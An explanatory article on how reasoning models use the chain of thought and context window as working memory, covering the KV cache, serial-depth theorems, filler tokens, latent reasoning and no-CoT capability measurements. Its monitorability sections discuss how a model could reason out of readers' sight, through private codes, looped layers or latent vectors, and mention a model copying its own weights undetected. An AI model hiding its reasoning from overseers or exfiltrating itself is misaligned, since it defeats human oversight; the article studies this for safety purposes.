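# Context windows and chain-of-thought scratchpads as working memory in reasoning models

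## What a language model keeps between one token and the next

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question in small pieces, one at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out their working at length before they answer. A model may restate the problem, try an approach, note a partial result, and sometimes retract it. These models are called reasoning models, and the working is called their chain of thought (CoT).

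A model writes out intermediate steps for much the same reason that a person does long division on paper. Apart from the text itself, the network keeps almost nothing from one token to the next, so it generally has to write down any partial result that a later step needs. The text thus serves as working memory, which here means information that a system holds and changes while doing a task. The term describes this function and does not imply a likeness to human working memory. A scratchpad is any text that a model writes for its own later use, such as a chain of thought or a notes file.

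People who rely on such a memory soon face practical questions: which tasks need written steps, what to do when a long job outgrows the available space, whether an answer is based on the working above it, and whether an assistant's account of its own memory is correct. The answers all depend on a fairly small set of mechanisms.

### Tokens, forward passes and the loop

A language model processes text as tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's technical description, *gpt oss*. The network handles only these numbers. Software converts the user's text into token numbers and converts the network's output back into text.

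A forward pass is one run of the network, from all the text so far to the next token. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, separates the steps involved. The network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A selection rule then picks either the highest-scoring entry or a random one, with high scores favoured, and the software appends the pick to the sequence and runs the network again. Later passes work from this sequence of tokens, never from the characters on the user's screen. Each pass can take in only a limited stretch of the sequence, called the context window, and developers state its maximum length in tokens.

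Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the whole procedure as one line:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

The model $M$ starts with the user's input, $S_0$. On each pass, it computes one token from the current text, $S_k$, and that token is added to the end to form the input to the next pass. This can be written as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $\oplus$ means appending. Random selection could produce different tokens from the same text, so the random seed is counted as part of the call. This makes $M$ a pure function, meaning that the same text and seed always give the same token.

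Each pass can do only a limited amount of work, because a hard token goes through the same number of layers as an easy one. Capacity rises slightly with each input token, as Levy and colleagues note, but by a fixed amount, whatever the token is. A problem too large for one pass has to be spread over several, and the text connects them.

Their worked example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. To get the next number, one multiplies the earlier numbers in pairs, first with last, second with second-to-last and so on, and adds up the products. Suppose a function stands in for the model and adds one number to the text per call until it reaches the sixth. After five calls the text holds 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. The sixth call reads those five numbers, works out 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, and appends 42. Each call leaves only its result in the text, which gives the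 next call the numbers it needs, and the intermediate arithmetic, including these five products, is not recorded.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the loop with a person in a room, solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval they have enough time to read the board, think, and add one word, and they repeat this until the solution is on the board. A sensible solver would write down intermediate results, and might do several sums in their head for each one they write. They might also use a private shorthand that an onlooker would misread, which is one reason Levy and colleagues deny that reasoning tokens faithfully explain the computation. The board represents the text, each word represents a token, and the ten seconds represent the fixed capacity of a forward pass.

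### What the KV cache adds

The whiteboard analogy understates what the model keeps. A solver who wakes with no memory and finds "14" on the board has only the number. The network recovers more than that because of how its layers read earlier text.

Inside each layer the network holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the sequence. From that vector it derives three more: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, at position $t$, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $t$. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and then blends the values in those proportions:

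$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key vector, and softmax is the function that turns raw match scores into weights. This operation, called attention, is the only way one position in the text affects another within a pass. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) observes that the formula uses only the newest query, but it uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Those keys and values don't change as the text grows, since each token attends only backwards, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

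Storing these vectors saves time but uses memory in proportion to the length of the sequence, as *More Value per Key* (2026) explains. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3-4B, a small open-weight model with 34 layers. A token's number in a vocabulary of 200,000 fits in 18 bits, so the vectors stored for each token take up about 60,000 times as much space as the number itself.

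The software could delete the cache at any moment and rebuild it from the text, because every entry is computed from the tokens and the network's fixed parameters. The cache is therefore not a second memory, despite its size. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models of up to four billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache, then again without it, feeding the entire sequence through the network at every step. All 30 tokens matched on all six models, and the runs without a cache took between 1.7 and 3.8 times as long. The test was short and the models were small, but the result is what the equations predict.

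Computers store these numbers at limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the last digits, and the cached and uncached computations add things up in different orders. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two on three open-weight models and found that the choice of token differed in about 1% of cases at 16-bit precision and never at 32-bit. (Their main experiment found different output in every one of 31,500 pairs of runs, a result that is hard to reconcile with the 1% and probably shouldn't be relied on until someone repeats it.) "Recomputable" is therefore exact as mathematics and very nearly exact in practice. Rounding can change which token is chosen when two candidates are nearly tied, but it doesn't give the model somewhere to store a partial result.

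Only the text persists, but a person reading it can't see everything the model uses. In the Catalan number example, a network processing the token "14" might also compute a product that it will use for the next term. That product is stored in the vectors at that position. The text still determines those vectors, so the next pass can retrieve the product through attention whether the software cached them or computed them afresh, but a reader can't see it in "14". Levy and colleagues revise the whiteboard story to account for this in a shorter web version of their paper. Before the clock starts, the solver re-reads the board from the first word and tries to predict each word in turn, which reconstructs the mental work that led to the text.

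The equations in Qasim and colleagues imply a limit on this unwritten route. The keys and values of a layer come from the vectors entering that layer and affect only the vectors leaving it, so information moves only up the stack. If a partial result first forms at layer 20 of a 34-layer model, later tokens can use it only in the layers above, and further unwritten steps move the result higher until no layers remain. A written token, however, enters again at the bottom of the stack, so the next pass can use all 34 layers to work on it. Hidden intermediate results can therefore save some writing, but a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

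### The chain of thought as ordinary text

A model generates its chain of thought and its answer with the same network and vocabulary, one token at a time, and only a few marker tokens separate the two.

Closed products hide these markers, but they are visible in open-weight models such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained on a format called harmony. Each harmony message has a header and a body. The header names the speaker's role and, for the model's own messages, one of three channels. The "analysis" channel carries the chain of thought, "final" carries the answer for the user, and "commentary" carries most calls to outside tools. Special tokens with reserved numbers mark the start of the message, the channel name, and the start and end of the body. Another special token signals that the model has finished, and the software then stops the loop.

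In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the sum of 2 and 2. The model's complete output is 36 tokens, of which 18 are the chain of thought, 8 are the answer, "2 + 2 = 4," and 10 are markers and labels. The chain of thought is a short remark that the question is simple arithmetic and needs an answer. The digit 2 is token 17 in the vocabulary, and that token appears in both the chain of thought and the answer.

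Ronacher (2026) writes in *What Is Reasoning* that reasoning traces "really are just text". Ordinary parsing software outside the network detects the analysis channel and sends what follows to a separate stream. The system message is the block of instructions at the top of the context. In gpt-oss, a line in it sets reasoning to low, medium or high, and the model has been trained to write less or more accordingly. DeepSeek's models use one marker to open the thinking and another to close it. One program that Ronacher describes switches thinking off by inserting the closing marker in advance, so the model continues as if its thinking were already finished.

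Product developers decide how much of this text users see. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers who build on the open models not to show end users the raw chain of thought, because it can contain harmful material or reveal instructions the developer meant to keep private. It recommends showing a summary instead, written by a second model that also screens for harmful content, as ChatGPT does.

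OpenAI's programming interface doesn't show the reasoning tokens of its closed models, although OpenAI bills them as output and they take up room in the context window. A response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. If it hits its length limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer can pay and receive no visible answer. OpenAI suggests initially setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

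Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. Claude Opus 5.5 and most other recent models return an empty field by default, though a developer can request a summary written by a different model. In either case, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, the model's working memory, which only Anthropic can decrypt. The developer sends this copy back unchanged with later messages, and the server decrypts it to restore the original text. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, and the server ignores any text a developer adds to an empty field.

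### Four stores

Boman divides the pipeline into seven stores, including the model's parameters, the token history, the temporary working state (which includes the KV cache) and the output as the user sees it. This level of detail suits tracing an error to the stage where it occurred, but a coarser division into four is easier to use for questions about memory.

| Store | What it holds | What changes it | How long it lasts |
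|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters that training produced | Further training; a conversation leaves them alone | Until the developer releases a new version |
| Context window | Instructions, messages, tool results, the model's own output | Every new token, and any software that adds or removes text | As long as the software keeps supplying the text |
| Chain of thought | Working on the way to an answer | The model, one token at a time | Normally until the answer is complete; products differ after that |
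| External memory | Saved facts, notes files | The model through a tool, the user, or other software | Until someone deletes it |

The chain of thought is in the context window while the model is writing it, but it has its own row because products hide it, and some drop it between turns while keeping the visible messages. The KV cache has no row because it is computed from the contents of the context window and can be rebuilt from them. External memory affects an answer only after software copies some of it into the context window.

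Between two messages in a conversation, the network is idle and holds nothing about the exchange. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface resend everything each time, which Anthropic lists as the system prompt, the tools, the earlier messages and the encrypted blocks of reasoning. OpenAI lets developers point to a stored response instead, so that its servers supply the earlier text. Either way, the model can use the start of a conversation only because software outside the network has included it in the input again. If that software leaves out a message, the model has no trace of it unless a later message repeats the content.

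A reasoning model's text can serve the same function as human working memory. Both can hold intermediate results, such as the carried digit in a sum, and both have limited room. According to Levy and colleagues, the comparison fails mainly at the word "scratchpad". People use a scratchpad to supplement a memory that persists without it, whereas the model's tokens are all that carries over from one pass to the next. A person who loses their notes halfway through a calculation still knows what it was about, but a model without its text has only its weights, which contain nothing about the current task. A person can also replace a wrong figure in memory with the right one, while a model has to write the correction after the mistake, and both stay readable until some software removes one. The model has an advantage in recovering earlier work. Someone who returns to old notes recovers part of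 the thinking behind them, perhaps wrongly, whereas the network recovers the internal work behind every token in its window, and that work is the same each time apart from rounding.

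## Deciding whether a task needs written steps

An unwritten result can only move up through a fixed number of layers, so a task needs written steps when its longest chain of dependent steps is too long for one pass. The length of that chain is the task's serial depth, which has little to do with the total amount of work. Adding a thousand separate pairs of numbers is a lot of work, but no sum depends on another, so a network can compute many of them in parallel. By contrast, if someone applies a good hash function (a fixed procedure that scrambles a number) a thousand times, each time to the previous result, nobody knows how to get the last result without computing the earlier ones. Most tasks fall between these two examples, and it is often hard to tell where from the wording of a question.

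### Five cups and eight swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two at a time. The task is to work out where each cup ends up.

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | E B D C A |
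| 7 | 1 and 5 | A B D C E |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | A B E C D |

A model that writes the order after every swap does the same small amount of work each time, because each row depends only on the row above and one swap. Eight hundred swaps would take eight hundred rows, and the method would still work as long as the text fitted in the context window and the model made no mistakes.

A model that must answer at once has one pass to combine all eight swaps. If it applies them in order, using one or a few layers for each, it runs out of layers on a long list. A faster method is possible because any run of swaps is equivalent to a single rearrangement. Swaps 1 to 4 together turn ABCDE into ECDAB. Swaps 5 to 8 together move whatever is in positions 4, 5, 1, 2 and 3 into positions 1 to 5, in that order. The network can work out both rearrangements at the same time, since neither depends on the other, and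 then apply the second to ECDAB, which gives ABECD.

Each half splits in two again, so eight swaps take three rounds of combining and 1,024 swaps take ten. Tracking the cups therefore requires much less serial depth than the length of the list suggests. In principle, a network with a few dozen layers could handle a very long list this way. But training may not have produced a network that does so, and a model that has only learned to apply swaps in order will fail on far shorter lists.

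### What theorems say about fixed depth

Theorists ask what happens as the input grows while the network stays the same. Their results concern the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem belongs to it if a circuit of fixed depth can solve it, however long the input, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, growing only with the logarithm of the input length. Multiplication and sorting are both in TC⁰. Five cups probably aren't. Barrington showed in 1989 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as anything in NC¹, a class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can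 solve. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass. (With four cups, a fixed-depth method exists, which shows how little a task's appearance reveals.)

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the same reasoning to school mathematics. If the same conjecture holds, a transformer of fixed depth that directly answers arithmetic expressions or systems of linear equations would have to grow faster than any power of the problem's length. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the working in the usual form. They also trained models on these problems. Models that had to answer directly failed as the problems got longer, while models trained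 on written solutions learned to produce correct ones.

The number of steps also matters, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). A transformer gains very little if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length $n$. A text that short can take at most some power of $n$ different forms, so a fixed-depth circuit can check them all at once to find the one the model would write. A number of steps proportional to $n$ is enough for any task with a fixed set of possible states, such as tracking the five cups, which have only 120 possible orders.

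*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives perhaps the clearest explanation of how written steps let a model compute more. Any computation on a fixed input length can be drawn as a circuit of simple logic gates. On each pass, the model looks up the earlier values that one gate needs and writes that gate's output as a token. With $T$ written tokens, it can therefore run a circuit of $T$ gates, however deep.

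| Written steps, for input length $n$ | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰; less still if precision is constant | Precision grows with log $n$ at most |
| About log $n$ | Hardly more than with none | As above, with a fixed vocabulary |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every task with a fixed set of states, including the cups | A slightly generalised form of the network's normalisation step |
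| Some power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | As above; Li and colleagues use constant precision, vectors that grow with log $n$, and weights that may differ for each input length |

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give the number of swaps at which a particular model will fail. They are useful for distinguishing tasks that a model with more layers or training might do in one pass from tasks that any fixed network will fail to do in one pass once inputs are large enough.

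### Filler tokens

A written step carries a result back to the network's bottom layer and adds a position in the text where the network can do more computation. Researchers have separated these two effects by replacing the written steps with meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots.

Every dot passes through all the layers, so the network can compute at its position. But the dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. They make room for more parallel work without adding serial depth. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) with a puzzle in which the model must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Each triple can be checked independently, so the network can check many at once at the dots. Their small models solved the puzzle only with dots. For the cups, dots might help a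 model that uses the halving method by giving it more places to combine swaps, but they can't add another round of combining once the layers are used up.

Getting models to use filler was difficult at first, as *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) recounts. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that filler did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Pfau's models needed detailed supervision during training, and Goyal and colleagues, in 2024, got gains mainly when filler was present in both pretraining and later training. Newer models seem to manage without such help. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* found that models can solve longer maths problems, with no written working, if the prompt repeats the question or adds filler. Extra text can therefore improve an answer even when it adds no information,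 so a test of written steps has to account for the effect of length alone.

### The argument that hard tasks must use the text

If long chains of reasoning have to pass through the text, someone reading the text should be able to see part of them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a case for AI safety on this. It distinguishes between a model that needs to write its reasoning down to do a task and one that merely tends to. The need comes from the architecture and should be harder to remove than the tendency, which can change with training or disappear if a model has some reason to hide its reasoning.

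Korbak and colleagues' central claim is that transformers "must use chain of thought as a form of working memory" on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can read this text by default. The first part rests on the architecture, in which information moves through the layers in one direction and can return to earlier layers only as written text. The readability of that text is an observation about current models, which learn from human text and so far mostly use words in their usual meanings. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the architecture rules out a private code, and that relevant reasoning may stay out of the text even on a hard task.

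For an ordinary transformer, the point about layers is very hard to dispute. The phrase "sufficiently difficult" is weaker, because it isn't quantified and a task that is difficult for a person may not require many serial steps. A contest problem may take a student 20 minutes, most of it spent finding the right idea. A network trained on thousands of similar problems might recognise the idea in one pass and have only a handful of dependent steps left. The safety case also holds only if dangerous acts, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer undetected, require long chains of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the worst harms but leave the general question open.

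So the argument establishes that there is a threshold, but not where it lies for any given model. Finding it takes measurement.

### What models can now do without writing

No-CoT capability is what a model can solve when it must answer without writing intermediate steps. One way to put a number on it borrows from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The evaluators collect problems, estimate how long a person needs for each, and fit a curve to the model's results:

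$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length of problem that the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research did this with easy maths problems that models had to answer immediately. For the human times, it used estimates by the language model Claude Opus 4.5 of how long a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, would take. Redwood judged these estimates roughly reasonable but would have preferred real measurements. An error that affected all the times equally would change the horizon in minutes but not the comparison between models.

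The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has a no-CoT maths horizon of 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from that month, describes this as far above earlier GPT models and above their trend, and gives 5 to 9 minutes as the range expected from Astra's general ability. The Institute warned that it had limited time for testing and that the figure might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

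*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports the same conclusion with a separate test on 37 benchmarks from several fields. It estimated a time horizon of 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and it is hard to fit a curve to so many scores near the maximum. Leaked answers might still have raised some scores, but they are a less convincing explanation for gains across so many kinds of task. The gains were large on tasks with dependent steps, where one would expect a model to need written reasoning most. These tasks included hashing, following a chain of references through a table, and the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

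None of this contradicts the limit on serial depth, because a model can improve a lot within a fixed number of layers by finding parallel methods, as with the cups, or by recognising results it would otherwise have to derive. Tasks that needed the chain of thought in an earlier model may therefore not need it in the next. Korbak and colleagues also wrote that fewer tasks will depend on written reasoning as models manage more complex reasoning internally.

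#### The link with prediction

The improvement seems to come largely from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), published on 10 November, reports that no-CoT reasoning improves with lower base-model perplexity and with some changes to the architecture. A base model is the network as it stands after pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen, and developers usually quote its logarithm:

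$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This is the average, over $N$ tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's published values for its own test text: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%.

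Predicting text slightly better can require a lot of unwritten reasoning, because much published text leaves steps out. For example, a solution may set up an equation and give the answer on the next line, so a model predicting that answer has to solve the equation within a forward pass. Pretraining therefore gives models practice in answering without written steps. This is a likely reason for the link, though OpenAI's summary doesn't establish it.

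draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence in December and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the no-CoT ability of the finished model. The timing fits as well. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Most of the progress up to late 2025 thus came from later training and from written reasoning. The jump in what Astra can do without writing came after pretraining had started to improve again. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, gave the same explanation in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he linked better pretraining to models that are much smarter even without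 verbalised reasoning.

Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a developer divides text into tokens, so values from different companies aren't directly comparable. Newer models also differ from older ones in many ways besides perplexity, so a correlation across a few generations doesn't show how much of the gain each change produced. OpenAI calls no-CoT capability an imperfect proxy for how easily people can monitor a model, but still expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the decline in visible reasoning partly to the wish to save computing costs.

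#### The report that Astra loops its layers

A network can also gain serial depth by sending its vectors through the same layers several times before it chooses a token. Engineers call such a network a looped transformer and the technique recurrent depth. Twenty layers used three times allow a chain of 60 dependent operations without writing any tokens. For the cups, this helps more than a few extra words, because a loop passes on whole vectors at every position in the text, while a written token passes on one choice from a vocabulary. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that repeating layers about log $n$ times is enough for tasks with a fixed set of states. The same number of written tokens is probably not enough.

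In September 2026, The Information, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development, reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, describes the dispute that followed among safety researchers, who said that Astra reasons less in visible text. The Information's report is still unconfirmed. Pachocki replied that the computation in OpenAI's current models has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*), which limits how much looping there can be but doesn't establish whether there is any. The commentary treats the loop as a fact, but in December draganover still wrote that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer.

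How much a factor of two matters depends on the task. For repeated hashing, twice the depth allows roughly twice as many rounds. For the cups, doubling the depth in principle squares the number of swaps the network can handle with the halving method, because each extra round of combining doubles the length of the list it can process. Pachocki's figure is therefore compatible with a modest effect or a fairly large one. OpenAI staff attributed the loss of monitorability to a jump in Astra's general ability and thought architecture played little part. The company's November study lists some architectural changes among the things that improve no-CoT reasoning, but it doesn't establish how much they contributed to Astra.

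Outsiders could judge such claims more easily if developers published a measure of depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes one, based on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026). It is the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. If written tokens count as readable and internal vectors don't, an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth depends on its number of layers, and every loop adds to it.

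### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A looped model runs its layers more than once before producing each token. Latent reasoning can also replace the chain of thought by carrying intermediate results in the network's internal vectors instead of readable text.

Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, feeds the top layer's vector back in as the input at the next position instead of picking a token. Kshirsagar (2026) explains in *The Weight of Silence* that picking a single token discards whatever else the vector contained, such as a second plausible next step. After feeding back a fixed number of these vectors, called "thoughts", the model returns to writing words. Training starts with written solutions and gradually replaces more of their steps with thoughts. Because each vector re-enters at the bottom layer, Coconut adds serial depth much as written steps do, but people can't read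 the thoughts. Ten thoughts in a 12-layer network allow a chain of computation through about 120 layers.

Aichberger and Hochreiter's method, Reasoning in Memory, appends a fixed number of memory blocks to the question. Each block consists of an opening marker, two special tokens and a closing marker, and the blocks are identical for every question. The model learns to use them in two stages. In the first, it predicts the next written step of a sample solution after each block without seeing the other written steps, so it can use only the question and the blocks. In the second, it predicts the final answer after every block.

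All the blocks go through the network in a single pass, which makes the method fast but adds no serial depth. The blocks are filler tokens with better training, and Aichberger and Hochreiter themselves place them in that tradition. They still report that the method matches or beats other latent methods on grade-school maths problems, using GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models. If that result holds, either these problems need little serial depth or the methods that add depth use it poorly.

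Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested what latent thoughts contribute by removing them. They trained versions of GPT-2 small separately on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on a task where the model follows links in a graph to decide which of two places they lead to. The methods they compared included CODI, which compresses written reasoning into vectors, and a control that replaces the vectors fed back into the model with learned pause tokens. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

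| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Written chain of thought | 79.0 | not applicable | 41.9 | not applicable |

Removing the thoughts greatly reduced Coconut's and CODI's performance in arithmetic but made no real difference on the graph task, which suggests that the graph task doesn't need the extra steps. Many of the arithmetic problems may not need them either. The Coconut model in the fourth row, whose training sometimes mixed in material from other stages, did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, and its 39.1% came close to the result with a written chain of thought. So a network of this size can solve many of these problems directly if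 its training prepares it to. The large drop in the ordinary Coconut model shows that the model had come to rely on its thoughts, but not that the task requires them.

The graph result is easier to interpret, because models that answer just as well without their thoughts don't need them for this task, at least at the sizes tested. Aswal and colleagues also found that patterns earlier work had taken as signs of a search or a hidden scratchpad appeared in control models that lacked the mechanism in question. Kshirsagar got a similar result in chess with a much larger model, Qwen3-14B. Replacing the latent thoughts with random noise of the same magnitude left the share of legal moves unchanged, and removing them lowered it only slightly. That is one single-author preprint, and it concerns the legality of moves more than their quality, but it is another case where the presence of a working space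 was little evidence that the model used it.

### Measuring the gap

A direct way to decide whether a task needs written steps is to test the model on the same problems with and without them, at several levels of difficulty, and see where the results differ. This is more useful than calculating the task's serial depth, which nobody will do for most practical tasks and which would not show what a particular model has learned.

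1. **Find something that lengthens the chain.** With the cups it is the number of swaps, for example 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. In a spreadsheet it could be the number of cells that depend on one another, and in a contract the number of clauses that a reader must follow to reach the one that applies. Making the input longer without adding dependent steps tests something else.
2. **Write new problems.** Published ones may have been in the training data, which is the doubt that hangs over Astra's 30 minutes. A short program can generate any number of swap lists along with the correct answers.
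3. **Ask for an answer of one token where possible.** "Which cup is in position 3?" is better than asking for the whole order, because a longer answer gives the model several passes. Guessing gets this question right one time in five, so 20% is the floor.
4. **Make sure that the direct condition is direct.** Reasoning and tools must be off, and a few solved examples help the model to give the answer first. A product may still generate hidden reasoning, so the count of reasoning tokens should be zero. Some models don't offer the choice. OpenAI hasn't made Astra's no-reasoning mode public, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, and at its lowest public setting a tester would be measuring short reasoning instead of none.
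5. **Add a filler condition.** Repeat the question, or insert a row of dots, and again ask for an immediate answer. Any gain here comes from extra room for computation, since the model has written nothing down.
6. **Use enough problems.** With 200 at each level, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

Suppose a model gets 96% of four-swap problems right with or without written steps. At 32 swaps, it gets 24% without steps, 27% with filler, and 93% with steps. This model doesn't need to write for four swaps, and whatever it writes there may be habit. At 32 swaps, it is close to guessing unless it writes. If filler had raised the score to 80%, the model would mostly have lacked room for parallel work, and the result would be weak evidence that the task needs written state.

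Low scores in both conditions are harder to interpret. The model may not understand the task, or it may write the wrong things down. It may also make small errors that add up. A model that gets each written swap right 99% of the time will complete 64 of them without an error only about 53% of the time. Reading the written rows usually reveals the cause.

The gap depends on the model as well as the task. The Coconut results suggest checking whether a model does badly without written steps because its training gave it little practice at answering directly. If the weights are available, a tester can train a copy to answer directly and repeat the comparison. If the gap remains across several models trained this way, and grows as the chain gets longer, the task is the more likely cause. Even then, the comparison shows only that the model needs some written steps at that difficulty. Testing whether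 a particular answer used the text above it requires changing that text.

When a model can do a task with or without written steps, the computation required may decide which to use. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model set to reason for longer can match a larger one set to reason briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computation. Someone who wants to read the model's reasoning might accept the extra computation. They should also choose tasks well beyond the point where the two curves separate, and repeat the comparison with every new version of the model, since the next one may be able to do 32 swaps without written steps.

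## Writing intermediate results so that later steps can use them

A model that writes down every swap can still lose track of the cups, because a later pass has to find the right row and read it correctly. Accuracy therefore depends on what the model writes and where, as well as on whether it writes anything.

Early language models rarely wrote out their working unless researchers trained or prompted them to. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues trained models on examples that included the steps of a calculation, such as the digits and carries of a long addition. The models learned to write these steps into a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that large models could write out their working without this special training, using a method they called chain-of-thought prompting. When the prompt contained a few solved problems with their working,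 the model wrote out working for the next problem too, and got more problems right.

Reinforcement learning then made the habit part of the model. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, and software adjusts its parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1. The reward depended only on a correct answer and the right format, yet R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and it began to go back over earlier steps, often after a "wait" or "alternatively". R1 also learned from curated examples of reasoning, some corrected by people, which may partly explain its human-sounding phrases.

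With enough training on one kind of task, a model's written reasoning can get shorter again. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained several models on programming, maths and common-sense questions. The reasoning got longer as accuracy rose, then got shorter while accuracy held steady. By the end, the models did about as well with reasoning switched off. They also got worse at tasks they weren't training on, from about when the reasoning began to shrink. The paper is short and its list of models differs between sections, so the pattern is suggestive at best, but it fits the earlier point that training affects which tasks need written steps.

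### One multiplication, right and wrong

To work out 347 × 68, a model can multiply by 8 and by 60 and add the results:

$$347 \times 8 = 2{,}776 \qquad 347 \times 60 = 20{,}820 \qquad 2{,}776 + 20{,}820 = 23{,}596$$

Suppose the model swaps two digits and writes 347 × 8 as 2,767 instead of 2,776. Adding 20,820 then gives 23,587. The addition is correct, but the answer is 9 too low. The last step doesn't include 347 or 8, so a model that carries out only that step cannot detect the error.

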